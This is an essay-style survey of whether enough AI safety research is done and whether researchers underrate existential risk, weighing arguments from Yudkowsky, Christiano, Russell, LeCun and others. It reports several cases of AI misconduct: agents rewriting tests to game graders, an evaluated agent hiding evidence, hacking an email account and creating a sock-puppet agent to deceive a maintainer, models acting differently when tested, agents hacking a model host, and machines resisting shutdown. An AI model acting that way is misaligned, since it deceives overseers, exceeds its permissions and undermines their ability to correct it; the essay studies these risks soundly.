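# Whether enough research goes into friendly AI, and whether AI researchers underrate the risks

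## What the two questions ask

Friendly AI is an early name for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) built so that its goals stay good for people. Most researchers now speak of aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what its designers or users intend rather than something else that happens to score well in training. People have asked two linked questions about the subject for more than two decades. The first is whether enough research goes into making advanced AI safe, given how much goes into making it more powerful. The second is whether AI researchers underrate the danger. Both are partly questions of fact, but "enough" and "underrate" each have several meanings, and people who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes only using different ones.

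The danger at issue is mostly existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which people survive but permanently lose control of it would count under the second half of this definition.

### Safety research and capabilities research

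Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. One example is finding a way to train a programming model with half the computing power and no loss of quality. AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks. One example is building a tool that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is about to give an answer it has internally marked as false. This tool helps users catch the model deceiving them, but doesn't make the model more capable.

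*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defined safety research for its respondents as any AI-related work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond what capability gains already do to lower those risks. Its examples include making models easier for people to interpret, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires) and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Counting that last example as safety research is generous, and any count of safety papers or researchers depends a good deal on what the counter includes. The definition also depends on the purpose of the work, which outsiders often have to guess.

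Training a chatbot on human feedback is both alignment work and product development. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these marks to predict people's preferences, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a chatbot follow instructions and turn down some harmful requests, which is alignment in a fairly ordinary sense. It also makes the chatbot a much better product.

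Researchers who care about safety disagree about how much work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI capabilities. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of the technique by someone who worked on it from 2017 to 2020, plays down its commercial importance but warns readers not to equate progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. One reader replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the model before it, and that ChatGPT's success was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. If that reader is right, some of the best-known alignment work of its time sped up the development of the technology it was meant to make safe.

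Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the single component that accounted for the most variation (about 71%) in the models' results on a dozen capability tests. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on two tests of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. So a test of whether people like a model's answers behaves much like another capability test, and a company can improve its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Their result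 does not show whether human feedback also makes models safer in ways the tests miss.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing because greater capability has mixed effects on safety. It proposes judging safety work by whether it improves safety relative to capability. In practice, researchers would test whether a new safety method also raises a model's scores on standard capability measures, such as accuracy at recognising images. If the safety gain is no larger than expected from the rise in those scores, the method has not done much for safety specifically.

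### How the worry arose

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out much of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. Draughts-playing programs of the time could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener (1960) concluded that a machine can be dangerous precisely because it outdoes its designers in some respect, since people may understand what it is doing only after it has done it. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better check beforehand that its goal is the one they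 actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, so the charge that people underrate the risk goes back as far as the worry itself.

The British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and he remarked that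 hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction. Yet Good opens the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He developed the paper from talks of 1962 and 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article from May of that year, defines it most plainly, as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The book-length version followed in June.

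In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that faster computers make AI easier to build but don't make it easier to build a friendly one, so delaying the research gains nothing. But he also expected friendliness to take comparatively little work. He thought even a rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done". On that view, a field with ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher might be well balanced. Yudkowsky later grew far more pessimistic, and by 2008 he was arguing that the great danger was people concluding too early that they understood AI. His early estimate still shows why a lopsided ratio alone may not mean that safety gets too little research.

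For another decade or so the subject stayed at the margins of computer science. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research into making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories. Yudkowsky signed, and so in time did three of the field's most eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that within days Elon Musk had promised $10 million for research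 grants in response to the letter. The letter made the subject respectable. The signatures are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the signatories thought AI was, because the text mentions "potential pitfalls" but never extinction, and someone who put the odds of catastrophe at one in a million could have signed it sincerely.

After that, safety research moved into the companies that build the most capable models, now usually called frontier labs. Their safety teams have not been very stable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to study AI more intelligent than people and dissolved it in May 2024. A successor, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026, according to Miao (苗, 2026), in the Chinese-language *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*. In July 2026 the company put safety and research under one vice-president as its head of safety left,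 Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject but disagree about whether a team still exists. Outsiders trying to count safety researchers often run into this kind of uncertainty.

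### Three standards of "enough"

The easiest standard to apply is expert opinion, by which there is enough safety research when AI researchers say there is. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70% wanted more. Respondents could give a direction but not an amount, so someone who would add a tenth to the present effort and someone who would multiply it by fifty could both answer "more". Either may have only a vague idea of what the present effort is.

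Economists would more naturally use a marginal standard, under which effort is sufficient when one more researcher, or one more million dollars, would do no more good in AI safety than in the best alternative use. Applying this standard requires estimating how much an extra researcher lowers the risk, which nobody has measured, and deciding how much weight to give people not yet born, on which philosophers disagree.

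A regulator of aircraft or nuclear plants would instead ask whether the risk is acceptable. By that standard, effort is sufficient once it has brought the chance of disaster below some tolerable level, regardless of how much the last bit of effort achieved.

It's easy to pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two hypothetical towns of 10,000 people each sit below a dam whose collapse would kill everyone in the town. Each town would accept a 1% chance of collapse over its dam's lifetime. In both towns, spending an inspector's salary on the hospital instead would save three lives.

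The dam at Upton has twenty inspectors and a 10% chance of collapse, because it stands on bad rock. A twenty-first inspector would lower that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, saving one life on average. The inspector's salary would do more good at the hospital, so Upton passes the marginal standard. It fails the standard of acceptable risk, because its risk is ten times the acceptable level. If the inspectors are calling for more colleagues, it also fails the standard of expert opinion.

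The dam at Netherby has a 0.5% chance of collapse and two inspectors, who both think two is enough. This staffing meets the standards of expert opinion and acceptable risk. But a third inspector would cut the chance of collapse to 0.3%, saving twenty lives on average, nearly seven times as many as the hospital could save with the same money. The dam is therefore badly understaffed by the marginal standard.

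Upton's case is more instructive for AI. The risk there is intolerable, but hiring inspectors is a poor remedy, and the town should lower the water or move. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is far too dangerous may conclude that the world needs more safety research, or that it needs slower development. An argument for more safety research is not automatically an argument for slower development.

### What "underrate" requires

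Researchers underrate a risk if they are less concerned about it than they ought to be. Surveys can roughly measure how concerned they are, but it is harder to establish how concerned they ought to be. Insurers can compare a driver's estimate of the odds of a crash with the record of crashes, but no such record exists for human extinction.

One substitute is other people's forecasts, but these are unreliable. Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters worded the question. If wording can change answers that much, it means little that researchers gave a lower number than some other group. Another possible benchmark is the strength of the arguments, but that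 is what the two sides dispute. A critic who says that researchers underrate the risk therefore needs to explain what they should have believed, and why.

The critic also has to say which failing they mean. The simplest is believing that the risk is small when the evidence shows it is large. A researcher who puts the odds of catastrophe at one in ten thousand underrates the risk in this sense if the evidence shows they are one in ten.

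Another researcher might accept that the risk is serious but think it someone else's job. That is often sensible, since most people who design engines do not investigate crashes. It becomes a mistake if nobody else is doing the job, or if only the people building the systems can do it. This attitude may be present in the survey by Grace and colleagues, who described the alignment problem to respondents and asked for their view of it. A majority called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and a majority thought it harder than other problems in AI, yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Those answers alone don't show complacency, since respondents may have thought the work premature, hard to make progress on, or already well enough staffed.

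Other people believe the risk is large but act as if it were small. A critic can make this charge without first settling how dangerous AI is, because the benchmark is the researcher's own belief. But conduct is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks disaster is quite likely may still join a leading company because they believe a more careless rival would otherwise build powerful AI first. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes research teams that reason this way, each convinced that its own motives are the purest and that it must therefore race ahead. An outsider can't tell whether someone makes this argument sincerely or because it is convenient, and a questionnaire about probabilities won't settle it either. That requires looking at how people and companies use their time, money and computing power, and at what they are prepared to give up.

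## The case that far too little is done and the field is complacent

People who say the world badly neglects AI safety usually rely on an argument with five steps, though few of them set it out this way:

1. Advanced AI could do vast and irreversible harm, up to human extinction.
2. Learning to align such systems may take longer than learning to build them.
3. Nobody earns money in proportion to the harm they prevent, so the market won't supply enough safety work.
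4. Safety work is currently tiny next to capabilities work.
5. More safety work would make disaster much less likely.

If all five are true, current effort falls far short of what the danger warrants. The last step often goes unstated and is the most open to doubt. The charge of complacency is a further claim about why so many people who could follow the argument haven't acted on it.

### Vast harm and little time

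Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if researchers build AI far beyond human ability with anything like today's methods. They argue that nothing halts AI progress at the human level, that very capable systems will probably pursue goals, and that the goals will probably be the wrong ones. They point to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. If AI moves just as quickly through the levels of ability at which people can survive its failures, engineers will have few failures to learn from.

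A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thinks this case remains unproven. The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. People may doubt the scale of the harm because they doubt that a misaligned AI would win, or doubt that time is short because they expect alignment to be fairly easy or weaker systems to give plenty of warning.

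Yann LeCun, who signed the 2015 open letter, disputes that time is short. He has long compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable as they built it. The behaviour of current models gives this view some support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and posts as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He remains very worried about later ones, largely because people can still check most of what today's models do but won't be able to check the work of systems much smarter than themselves. If he's right, success with current models is weak evidence that those smarter systems can be aligned.

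### Christiano's warnings

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, has made perhaps the most prominent recent case that time is short. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

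His argument about time starts with the automation of AI research, which he thinks could take several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their successors, and he thinks the field might make more progress in algorithms within six months than it has since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Alignment researchers would then have months to solve a problem they have worked on for decades.

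His argument about harm starts from how companies train AI agents. An agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. But the grader can reward only what it can detect. Suppose a programming agent has to fix a bug, and the grader scores it by whether the software passes a set of tests. An agent that fixes the bug will pass, and so will one that quietly rewrites the tests. If the grader misses the cheating, training reinforces it. If the grader detects and penalises it, the agent may learn to stop cheating or to cheat only where the grader can't see, and its scores look the same in both cases.

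Christiano fears that a capable enough agent trained like this will end up pursuing reward, or something that usually accompanied reward in training. People who want to correct the agent would then be obstacles to its goal, which would give it a reason to seek power and hide what it has done.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) reports an example he gave in Toronto in November. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, hacked an email account and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. The first agent treated a person as an obstacle to its score and lied to get past them. It was still a long way from an agent with lasting aims of its own,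 which a takeover would probably require, but the incident shows that the first part of Christiano's story can happen outside a thought experiment.

Developers would normally test for such tendencies, but Christiano says models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently after release.

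Christiano's estimates rose during the autumn. In September he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, warning that these numbers expressed his own beliefs and didn't come from a precise model. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano attributed his change of view partly to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence that capabilities are advancing fast, but they provide little evidence about how hard alignment is.

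Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, speaking at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, called the risk of a takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This doesn't directly contradict the 15% he gave in September, because that figure allowed for the chance that governments or companies would slow development. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. A risk near 50% might support that claim, but 15% alone would not, since cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada and a takeover might leave many people alive.

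### Who pays for prevention

Even a company that accepted all this would have reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Extinction would destroy the company too, so the reduction is worth about $2 billion on average to its owners. It would also save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people now alive. At a modest $1 million per life, that is worth $8 trillion, four thousand times the owners' gain, before counting anyone not yet born. A company that served only its owners would spend at most $2 billion on the reduction, and might refuse to spend even that if its rivals were spending less.

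Customers pay for some safety. A chatbot that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't, and nobody wants a programming agent that deletes their files. Anyone who trusts the market to provide enough safety must therefore assume that the failures that annoy customers have much the same causes as the failures that would kill them. This is partly plausible, since rewriting tests annoys an agent's buyer today and is, on Christiano's account, an early form of the dangerous behavior. But customers stop paying for a fix once they can no longer notice the agent's tricks, which is when the danger is greatest.

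### A third of the budget

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors made the best-known demand for a specific amount of safety work in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to funding for capabilities.

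The one-third figure is based on the size of the stakes and the idea that safety deserves something like equal treatment, not on a calculation of the likely returns on safety research. "Comparable" is a little loose, since a third for safety leaves up to twice as much for everything else. If budgets followed the same proportions as papers, the proposal would multiply the safety share by 11 to 33. But they may not, since one expensive training experiment can cost more than hundreds of papers. The figure is best read as a judgement by eminent researchers that the present balance is badly wrong. It isn't evidence that a third would be enough, or that a fifth would be too little.

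No major AI company or national government appears to have adopted the proposed one-third target. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured was smaller and covered only computing. A company could also reach a third partly by relabelling existing work, because the proposal covers making models more robust and more honest, and much of that work also improves the product. As Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing suggests, a company could meet the target on paper without doing much more to prevent a catastrophe.

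### Whether more effort would help

A small research effort amounts to neglect only if a larger one would achieve something. Hardly anyone works on perpetual motion machines, for example, but that isn't neglect, because more work wouldn't produce one. The argument that too little safety research is done therefore depends on what more of it would achieve.

Hubinger illustrates the problem with a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The chart ranks how hard AI safety might be, from trivial, through building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving the mathematical problem of P versus NP, to impossible. If safety is easy, companies will probably solve it in the ordinary course of business, and if it is impossible, extra researchers will achieve nothing. Additional effort matters most somewhere in the middle, where solving the problem takes a large, deliberate effort. So a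 very pessimistic view of alignment can weaken the case for more research, just as a very optimistic one does.

MIRI's position supports this. Bensinger and colleagues accept that the harm is vast and time is short, but they call for "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" as the way people might avert the catastrophe, and don't suggest that a larger research budget would be enough. They think humanity is in the position of Upton, one of the two towns in the previous section.

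Christiano is only a little less pessimistic about research. By Patel's summary, he thinks better graders and fixes for gamed rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Many approaches with modest odds could still add up to good odds. Suppose each approach has a 30% chance of working and they succeed or fail independently. Going from two approaches to five would then raise the chance that at least one works from 51% to 83%, which would make the three extra research programmes well worth paying for.

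But the approaches may all fail for the same reason. If each depends on scoring a model's behaviour, and capable models learn to behave well whenever someone is scoring them, then five approaches together have the same 30% chance of working as one. Christiano's own account of how models game their grading makes this worry hard to dismiss. The worry is a reason to fund methods that don't rely on behaviour, such as reading a model's internal activity, rather than expand all existing work.

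Some research takes years because each step depends on the last, and money that arrives in the final year can't make up for the lost time. That is a reason to have started long ago and to expect less from a late rush. According to Patel, however, Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves find the solution during the period of rapid progress. If they do, human work done now might look negligible beside theirs, but it might also be what allows people to judge whether the AI systems' solution is any good.

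The argument therefore supports more safety research fairly well, at least of the kinds most likely to fail independently of one another. It supports any particular large multiple of present effort much less well, because nobody knows where on Olah's scale the problem lies, and the value of an extra researcher depends greatly on where it does.

### Overrated understanding

More attempts at alignment also help only if researchers can tell which ones have worked, and Yudkowsky doubted that they could. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) opens by describing a field with a long record of promising too much. He attributed this record to how easily people come to believe that they understand AI when they don't. He thought the usual explanation, that AI is hard, was not enough, because building a star from hydrogen is hard too, and astronomers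 don't have a reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver them.

Yudkowsky traced part of this to anthropomorphism, the habit of imagining other minds as human ones. In a draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2006), he described a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When retelling the stories or answering questions about them, many people described Uncomp as attending to one thing at a time, as a person would. The experiment shows that people can make this mistake even about a machine they have just heard described as nothing like themselves, but the subjects weren't AI researchers, so it doesn't show that experts make it too.

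Yudkowsky also contrasted civil engineers with alchemists. An engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons, because engineers choose designs they understand and add a margin of safety. Alchemists badly wanted lead to turn into gold but had no comparable reason to expect it would. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would keep adding algorithms that worked until they had a powerful AI they didn't deeply understand, and would then expect it to be friendly with no better reason than the alchemists had. He worried less about ignorance alone, writing that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly "if you know you don't know".

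Yudkowsky's chapter used a design by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and posture. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. That may be a fair complaint about terminology, but Yudkowsky's objection, that a machine can satisfy the measure without doing what its designer wanted, is close to what Christiano now says about agents and their graders.

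The chapter's prediction has partly held up. Developers did arrive at powerful systems whose inner workings they understand poorly, but the false confidence is harder to find, at least among the best-known people in the field. Hinton told the Toronto audience that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan for doing so, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Such people have plainly stopped claiming to understand these systems, so anyone who accuses them of complacency has to point to what they and their companies do.

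### The dismissals Russell collected

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, found plenty of complacency. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he collected reasons that researchers and others had given for not worrying and answered them one by one. Some are so weak that he seems surprised to have to answer them, such as the argument that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Russell replies that arithmetic isn't intelligence, and that skill at it gives a calculator no means of taking over anything.

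Others say that superhuman AI is impossible. Russell finds this odd coming from people who have spent decades insisting, against philosophers and other sceptics, that human-level AI is possible. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff while assuring the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. He also recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech in September 1933 dismissing the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

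A more serious dismissal is that worrying now is premature. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research group, once compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as how far off the problem is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. He suggests a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. AI has advanced so quickly that by late 2026 few people could repeat Ng's remark with much confidence.

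Russell argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, so people may not be able to simply switch off a dangerous one. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it if someone has switched it off. It would have this reason even without a survival instinct or any dislike of people. The argument assumes that the machine is capable enough to resist and single-minded enough to try. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to let people stop them.

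Russell's catalogue shows that some prominent people dismissed the risk for bad reasons. But he chose the examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. The risk could also be small even if the calculator argument is worthless.

### Why no alarm may ring

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no striking event would bring any private doubts researchers had into the open. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended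 not to care, the student reacted only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky attributes the difference to embarrassment, since each student wonders what the others think and doesn't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky thought that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that worked like an alarm, because people would be able to argue about what each new result meant. He noted that even inventors had misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. So Yudkowsky asked people who proposed to start worrying once the danger was closer what signal they were waiting for.

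The experiment is good evidence that a group can be in danger even when everyone in it seems calm. It can't show that AI is dangerous, since people are also calm when there is no danger. And the students had only a few minutes among strangers, whereas AI researchers have argued about the risks in public for years.

Some of the embarrassment has since faded, though no single event caused the change. A sitting member of OpenAI's board can tell a lecture audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and the company's chief scientist can say he hopes the industry slows down (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Yudkowsky had expected the alarm to make both talk and action acceptable, but attitudes to action have changed less. Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft,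 which might take six to twelve months, though he admits that few people agree with him.

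## The case that researchers judge the risk about right

Many researchers know the arguments for alarm and remain fairly calm, for reasons that don't require AI to be harmless. Some think runaway AI is too speculative or too distant to plan for, or that engineers will make AI safe as a normal part of building it. Others expect AI to change the world slowly and under human control, and would rather prepare society to withstand AI's failures than try to perfect its goals. Others say a great deal of safety research already exists, but people miss it because they look only for work on human extinction.

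### Too early to work on

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which Russell answered with his asteroid, is partly about timing and partly about whether very early work achieves anything. Someone who set out in 2015 to prevent crowding on Mars wouldn't have known where the settlers would live or how they would get their air, and would probably have wasted the effort. An engineer trying to make superintelligence safe, when nobody knew how to build it, was arguably in the same position.

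Andrew Ng told Splinter in a 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" from the technology of the day to the disasters Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were describing. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he said that almost all of deep learning's value still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. A program trained this way to sort photographs doesn't pursue goals, so a researcher worried about bad goals would find little to study in it. In 2017, Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, and that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs.

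One reader in an early online discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), pointed out that Ng had picked a case where premature work is clearly worthless, without addressing whether it might be worth doing for AI. Early work can at least train people and clarify the questions. The talk of sentience also left out the older worry that a machine could do harm without being sentient, as Wiener's bottle factory does when it ruins its owner.

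Whatever its merits in 2015, Ng's argument that the risk is too remote to work on doesn't fit 2026, when researchers can study agents that cheat to reach their goals.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a more careful version of the same attitude in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Twenty years ago, he writes, sceptics said that an AI takeover wouldn't come out of nowhere. People would first see agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and see AI solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The sceptics said that would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks these things have now happened, and he complains about people who respond by naming some new sign that would change their minds.

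The sceptics correctly predicted that warnings would come before any disaster. But this was a reason for calm only if people would act on the warnings, so anyone who held this view twenty years ago now has to say what they are doing in response.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft has aged better, because it doesn't depend on powerful AI being far away. He thinks engineers can't make a machine safe until they have one to test and repair. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with Time, he imagined someone in 1960 proposing to build the first transatlantic jet and send it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to do. He added that anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. On this view, a long list of imagined AI disasters is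 weak evidence of how likely any of them is.

LeCun has also argued that a takeover would need many mistakes at once. In a Facebook post that he marked as not really serious, he likened it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). The reasoning is sound if the mistakes are independent. If a disaster needs five such errors, each with a 10% chance, the odds are one in 100,000. But if one cause, such as a rush to release a product before a rival, tends to produce all five together, the odds could be close to one in ten.

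LeCun's comparison with aviation also has problems. Time's editors added a note to the interview about the human cost of the trial and error that made flying safe. Thousands of people died in crashes, but each crash left engineers alive to learn from it, and MIRI doubts that would be true of a failure by superhuman AI. LeCun also chose a technology that turned out well, and a harmful one such as asbestos would have supported a different conclusion.

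Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes LeCun's preference for systems that work towards explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. This is a real research programme, but someone would still have to specify the objectives and guardrails correctly, and the leading companies are mostly building language models instead. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a critical summary of his views, LeCun agreed with many safety researchers that language models are uncontrollable but thought they were too weak to be a threat.

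AI's progress in 2026 made it harder to argue that current AI is weak, and LeCun has partly conceded this. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so a system good at both could speed up the development of its successors even if it understood the physical world poorly.

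The rest of his position has hardly changed. He told the Seoul audience that an AI takeover is science fiction and that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that progress will come gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and rule over people. He said developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun also has "zero concerns" about the year's rogue agents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. LeCun blames the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents, and says such incidents are totally preventable.

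LeCun may well be right about the cause. But in 2016 he thought disaster unlikely because it would take stupid engineering mistakes, and he now says that one of the world's leading AI companies has been making them. He could reply that engineers learn from such mistakes and that the next sandbox will be more secure. That is a fair answer as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an October interview, Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, and said its dominance of public debate was very harmful. He attributed the fear mainly to naive young company employees, many of them not really engineers, and said he didn't see it among researchers. His account of who worries has no bearing on whether they are right, and it fits Hinton, Bengio and Christiano badly.

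All these arguments have a gap that Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute had pointed out a year earlier. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the deeper danger is the power that such AI would give people, and how much easier it would make building dangerous technologies. Being able to restrain an AI or shut it off doesn't help if the people controlling it want to do harm.

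### AI as normal technology

The most developed case for calm comes from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained under human control. They take misuse seriously, but say that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

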